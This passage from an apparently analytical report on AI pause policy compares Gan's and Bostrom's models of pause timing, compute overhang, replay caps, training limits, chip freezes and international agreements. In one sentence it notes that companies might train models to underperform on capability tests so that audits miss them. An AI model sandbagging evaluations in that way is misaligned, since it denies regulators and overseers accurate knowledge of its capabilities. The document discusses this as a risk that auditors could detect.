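Gan also calculates a version in which developers go back to using half their compute for capability research and catch up. A pause that begins at month 1.5 then leaves a risk of 20 percent, and the equations give nearly the same result for a pause at month 0. Catch-up therefore cancels about five of the 60 percentage points by which the pause reduced risk.

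Faster progress lowered risk when safety research was useless, but it raises risk here because researchers can now learn during the time spent at each capability level. Developers still spend less time with dangerous models, but safety researchers have only about 11 months after the restart instead of 18, and in this scenario the lost research time outweighs the reduced exposure. If the danger from steps also rose with the square of speed, the risk after the pause would be about 24 percent, still far below 75 percent.

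So catch-up can make a pause raise the risk of catastrophe instead of lowering it when safety research achieves little, but not when it works as well as Gan assumes. There is very little evidence for that assumption, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit another judgment from the AI Futures Project, that a well-run system of risk assessments could lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. It was Gan, not the Project, who treated that system as equivalent to a twelve-month pause. Much of the pause's benefit in the scenario therefore comes from Gan's assumptions.

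If safety research were only a quarter as productive, and full-speed development still carried a 75 percent risk, the pause with catch-up would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 55. If developers spent the pause serving customers, the pause would lower the risk by only 12 points, even at the original productivity. On these numbers, how developers use compute during a pause matters far more than how fast they progress after it.

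### The case for saving time until late

Many people who want to slow AI would still prefer to gain time later. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that time is worth more near the end, when researchers have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems late in the takeoff period to be useful for governance as well as alignment, so people could get more done in each month of delay.

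Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument. His paper asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that they will otherwise die of ordinary causes. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless the launch kills everyone. If p is the probability that a launch today would do so and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r per year, the best time to wait is

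t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

Suppose p is 50 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about nine years. If it removes half, they should wait about four years, and if it removes 90 percent, less than two. If it removes only 1 percent a year, they shouldn't wait at all, because too many of them would die before the launch became much safer.

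Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before the decisive systems exist, researchers have to study weaker precursors and guess which methods will carry over. Once a system capable of artificial general intelligence exists, they can study it directly and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress. After that, he expects progress to slow to roughly its old rate for several years and then become very slow.

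For many values of the initial risk, the best policy in Bostrom's model is a pause of a few months to a few years that begins when the system is ready. Speeding up beforehand can even be worthwhile, because it brings the windfall sooner.

Late pauses also allow for better decisions. In another version of the model, researchers keep testing the finished system while they make it safer. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. Decision-makers can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it doesn't. They don't have that evidence during an early pause of fixed length, because the system doesn't exist yet.

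### When waiting for better research pays

Gan tests the argument for late pauses by changing two assumptions, so that safety research can become more productive as models improve and knowledge gained on weak models can lose value when stronger ones arrive. The pause again lasts twelve months, capability compute moves to safety research, and no catch-up follows.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to begin | Risk after a pause at month 0 | Risk after the best start |
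|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A pause at the start is still best even if research later becomes three times as productive, as long as early knowledge keeps its value, because that knowledge protects people for the whole takeoff period. Waiting to pause is clearly better only if early knowledge also loses its value, and then it lowers the final risk by just three percentage points.

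Month 9.2 also isn't very late. Capability has risen less than a fifth of the way up Gan's scale by then, so this result gives little support for pausing just before top-expert-dominating AI. The best start is much later if takeoff is slow. With a 36-month takeoff period and the assumptions in the last row, it is month 26, and waiting until then is worth about six points.

A limit on monthly risk can also delay the pause. Take the assumptions in the last row of the table and an 18-month takeoff, and suppose the hazard may never exceed 0.15 a month. Only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy this limit. Knowledge from an earlier pause would have faded too much to protect the final models, and a later pause would begin after the hazard had already exceeded the limit. The best permitted pause leaves a risk of about 32 percent, compared with 27 percent for a pause at month 9.2.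 A regulator that focuses on the worst month may therefore accept more risk overall.

### How dangerous it is to hold a powerful model

Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they differ greatly on how dangerous it is to wait with a powerful model. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard at the end of the takeoff period is about 0.6 a month, even with the safety research that developers do while moving at full speed. At that rate, one month of waiting would carry a 45 percent risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's main model, the danger comes at launch, and the harm from waiting is mostly ordinary deaths, at a rate of 2.5 percent a year. He also considers a case where the death rate doubles when the system becomes available, which shortens the best pause only modestly.

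A late pause is therefore attractive if developers can keep a powerful system where it can do little harm. Bostrom imagines pausing before full deployment while researchers study the system in constrained environments. But a late pause, as this report uses the term, begins when AI systems are already doing most of a company's research. If they keep running throughout the company while capability research stops, Gan's assumption of a high state hazard is more realistic. Shutting them down would reduce that danger, but it would also remove the automated researchers that are supposed to make time at that stage so valuable.

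Bostrom and Gan also count different outcomes. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, so he gives great weight to deaths during a delay. He notes earlier work showing that, for someone who also cares about future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Gan measures only the probability of catastrophe and reports losses to customers separately.

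The case for an early pause depends on safety knowledge gained from today's systems carrying over to later models. Its supporters can accept that late research is more productive, as the second row of Gan's table shows, but not that most early research becomes obsolete.

Safety problems might even be harder to solve late. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes how regulators can learn about a technology's dangers by letting its use grow slowly. When its model includes efforts to reduce the harm, those efforts can become less effective as the technology spreads. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's windfall, though both could be true of AI. A powerful AI system might be easier to study in a laboratory but harder to make safe once millions of people and companies rely on it.

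The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in AI development, but it gives some practical reasons for starting earlier. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder might change its mind, or officials might not agree that the milestone has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous ones. Earlier restrictions would also set a precedent and give regulators practice. Bostrom warns of the opposite risk, that people will think an early pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help more.

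In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which is month 0 in Gan's model. Its members disagreed about starting immediately, partly because they expected the milestone at different times. Some thought an immediate start was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only weakly good.

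## Ways to end a pause without a jump

The chips that accumulate during a pause speed up AI progress afterwards only if developers use them for capability research. Gan calculates how much compute a developer would need to resume as if the pause had only delayed its research. Suppose the developer's compute doubles every six months and it normally gives half of that compute to capability research. After a twelve-month pause it has four times as much compute, so an eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. If it keeps to an eighth, research restarts at its old speed and every later capability arrives exactly twelve months late.

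Gan calls this a replay. The equation behind it is

x₀ × exp(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

K is the developer's total compute in a given month, G is its monthly growth rate, and x₀ is the usual share for capability research. The pause lasts τ months, and u is the number of months of development, excluding the pause. The right side is the research compute the developer would have had at stage u without a pause. The left side is the research compute it has at the same stage, τ months later, if it divides its usual share by the factor by which its compute grew during the pause. The two sides are equal at every stage, so the share stays at an eighth even as new chips arrive.

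For a pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period, a replay raises the residual delay from 5.2 months to the full 12 months. Developers would still cross the upper half of Gan's capability range in about three months, the same as without a pause.

### Holding developers to a small share

A replay requires a continuing cap on the share of compute used for capability research, and a longer pause requires a tighter cap. The table assumes that compute quadruples every year and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Both speeds are relative to the original path.

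| Length of pause | Share needed for a replay | Speed if the developer uses half | Speed with a hidden extra 1% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 1.4× | 1.02× |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 2× | 1.04× |
| 24 months | 3.1% | 4× | 1.15× |
| 36 months | 0.8% | 8× | 1.5× |
| 60 months | 0.05% | 32× | 4.6× |

A small amount of cheating hardly matters after a year, but after five years, one percent of a developer's compute is about 20 times what the rule allows. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, like the world's stock of chips, the rule would allow 0.5 percent of it after five years, and the same cheating would make research 1.7 times as fast.

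The calculation also assumes that no unused ideas build up during the pause. If new methods doubled the research that developers got from their capacity, they would need only a quarter of the compute to keep their old pace, and the permitted share after a twelve-month pause would have to be about 3 percent. A regulator couldn't know that figure in advance. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the permitted shares accordingly. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

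Gan assumes ideal enforcement but acknowledges that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder than distinguishing training from inference. To address this, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used compute set aside for safety to do capability research would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code out of safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start by setting aside about 5 percent of compute for safety research and raise the share to perhaps 25 percent once the arrangement worked.

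Customers can lose a lot under a replay, depending on who gets the spare compute. In Gan's strictest version, developers put all their spare compute into safety research during the twelve-month pause and the replay. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. In a milder version, the pause lasts 7.5 months, and the developer then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but still about half of the value of the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 2 percent in the strictest version and 8 percent in the milder one.

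If the cap collapsed or ended on schedule in a single day, developers could take their chips back from customers and safety teams, and research would speed up by the factors in the table's third column. A regulator could instead raise the allowed share from an eighth to a half over two years, which would add about 41 percent a year to research speed on top of its usual doubling. Two years is longer than the whole takeoff period in Gan's scenario, so the cap would have to last until the dangerous period was over.

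### Raising a training limit in steps

A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check than a share, because large runs need large clusters of chips. After a pause, the regulator could raise the limit a little at a time, and assessors could test each generation of models before developers trained the next.

The first limit after a pause would probably have to be lower than the old one. Suppose a twelve-month ban on new frontier models allowed experiments to continue, and methods improved 3.5-fold. A training run of the old size would then produce a much better model than before. To restart at the old level of capability, the regulator would have to cut the permitted size to less than a third of the old limit. If methods kept improving at that rate, raising the limit by 41 percent every three months would reproduce the earlier pace, at which training compute quadrupled each year.

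Developers could still make progress between steps through post-training and smaller experiments. This design is one of the least disruptive for customers, since every chip that isn't training can serve them. It also leaves one of the largest stockpiles of chips and methods, which together could raise effective compute up to 14-fold if the limit collapsed after a year.

### Limiting the supply of chips

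Governments could stop chips from accumulating during a pause. If research capacity did not grow in that time, developers could resume only at their old speed, even if the pause collapsed suddenly.

If a rule banned installing chips but not making them, finished chips would build up in warehouses, and owners with a data centre ready could have them running within weeks or a few months once the ban ended. A ban on production would prevent this stockpile but would be slow to reverse, because new fabs take years to build and chipmakers might lose skilled staff and suppliers during the ban.

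Chip limits alone might not hold back AI systems that do their own research, because better software could keep speeding up progress on a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out that possibility. In their model, a freeze on chips eventually slows algorithmic progress too.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* leans towards freezing chips and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software, but acknowledges two serious drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Extra compute may also be a safer way than better software to make AI more capable, because it lets developers run very large models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient models may reason in a form that people can't follow. In addition, customers and safety researchers would have to share a fixed supply of chips.

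Forethought would still start there because the choice is easier to reverse. A government that has held back chips can allow more if software turns out to be the greater danger, but once companies have built enormous data centres, the government would have to persuade them to give the centres up.

### Restricting research as well as training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit both AI training and research. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be lethal if people build it with today's methods. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of what Grok 4's training is estimated to have used, and would allow runs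 between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Members could change both thresholds later, so in principle they could end the pause in steps.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a limit on training would fail without such restrictions. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for a training run to a third each year, a run would need about 1/60,000 as much after ten years, and regulators would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

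The restrictions would apply to people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, and they suggest interviews and whistleblower protections. Owners would have to keep clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse.

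If this agreement collapsed, developers would have few new methods to use, but they would still have the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a country might then build superintelligence before others could stop it. Scrapping the chips and their supply chain might make that take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and because a harsher agreement would be harder to win support for.

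Their plan is meant to end the halt without restarting the old race. Members might lift the restrictions only once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and a globally monitored project was ready to develop AI cautiously. A single supervised project would have less reason to use every stored chip at once. But the halt could last decades, and it would need to survive many changes of government before it could end this way.

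### Plan A and its unused compute

The AI Futures Project has proposed nearly the opposite mix. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it calls Plan A, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, halt frontier development in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and resume it five years later (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). By the definitions used here, this is a very late pause.

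According to Forethought, the deal holds back software from about 2030, while compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. So the plan leaves a stockpile of chips and another of published algorithms that nobody may use.

Forethought calculates how much chips alone could speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, a collapse of the deal in 2033 would make the explosion 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year might take two weeks. A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, and the same explosion might take a day.

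The one-day figure comes from extrapolating an estimate across four orders of magnitude, and some training runs and experiments would take more than a day no matter how many chips developers had. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. Even if research speed rises only with the square root of compute, the year shrinks to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that a faster intelligence explosion adds little risk in the view of someone who already thinks it is almost certain to kill everyone. Someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent the explosion and puts the risk at 10 percent should worry that Plan A would supply the missing compute.

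The AI Futures Project proposed mutually assured compute destruction as a safeguard against this danger. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects to be struck in return. Here the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheater's data centres, since it would expect to lose its own. To prevent a quick recovery, it would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the industry that AI had built. Leaders might have only days to decide whether to wreck most of the economy.

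For the planned restart, somebody has to decide in 2040 that it is safe to continue, and how fast. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how governments would see and threaten each other's compute, but has no real procedures for making decisions.

The monitoring looks relatively cheap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

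### Why a long pause becomes easier to break

A growing stock of chips also weakens an agreement while it is still in force. Gan's paper on agreements models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower progresses in two ways:

speed of follower = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is copying, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. In Gan's example, δ is about 10.6 percent, and copying at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs twelve months to close a six-month gap.

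If both countries pause and the follower later breaks the agreement in secret, the gap between them is the same as when the pause began, because neither has become more capable. But by then the follower has more chips, and its own research goes faster. It would need 12 months to match the leader, which is still paused, if it began cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

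The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, even though its lead looks unchanged. An inspection system that reliably found violations within ten months would be good enough at the start, but it would detect a violation that began after a year more than a month too late.

More monitoring can make up for the lost time until it costs more than the agreement is worth. With the payoffs Gan chose, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the limit to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment to equal safety research moves it to 25.5. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows what governments would pay. In Gan's example, even if a rival overtakes the paused leader, the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

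The time to respond is even shorter when both countries have equal compute. A follower that has as many chips as the leader, is six months behind and has nothing to copy would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and in 1.2 months after two years. For a five-year pause like Plan A's, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about five days if compute keeps quadrupling every year. The catch-up time is about a month and a half if compute grows about 1.6-fold a year during the pause, roughly the rate Forethought reports for the later years of Plan A. If neither country adds chips, it stays at about five months however long the pause lasts.
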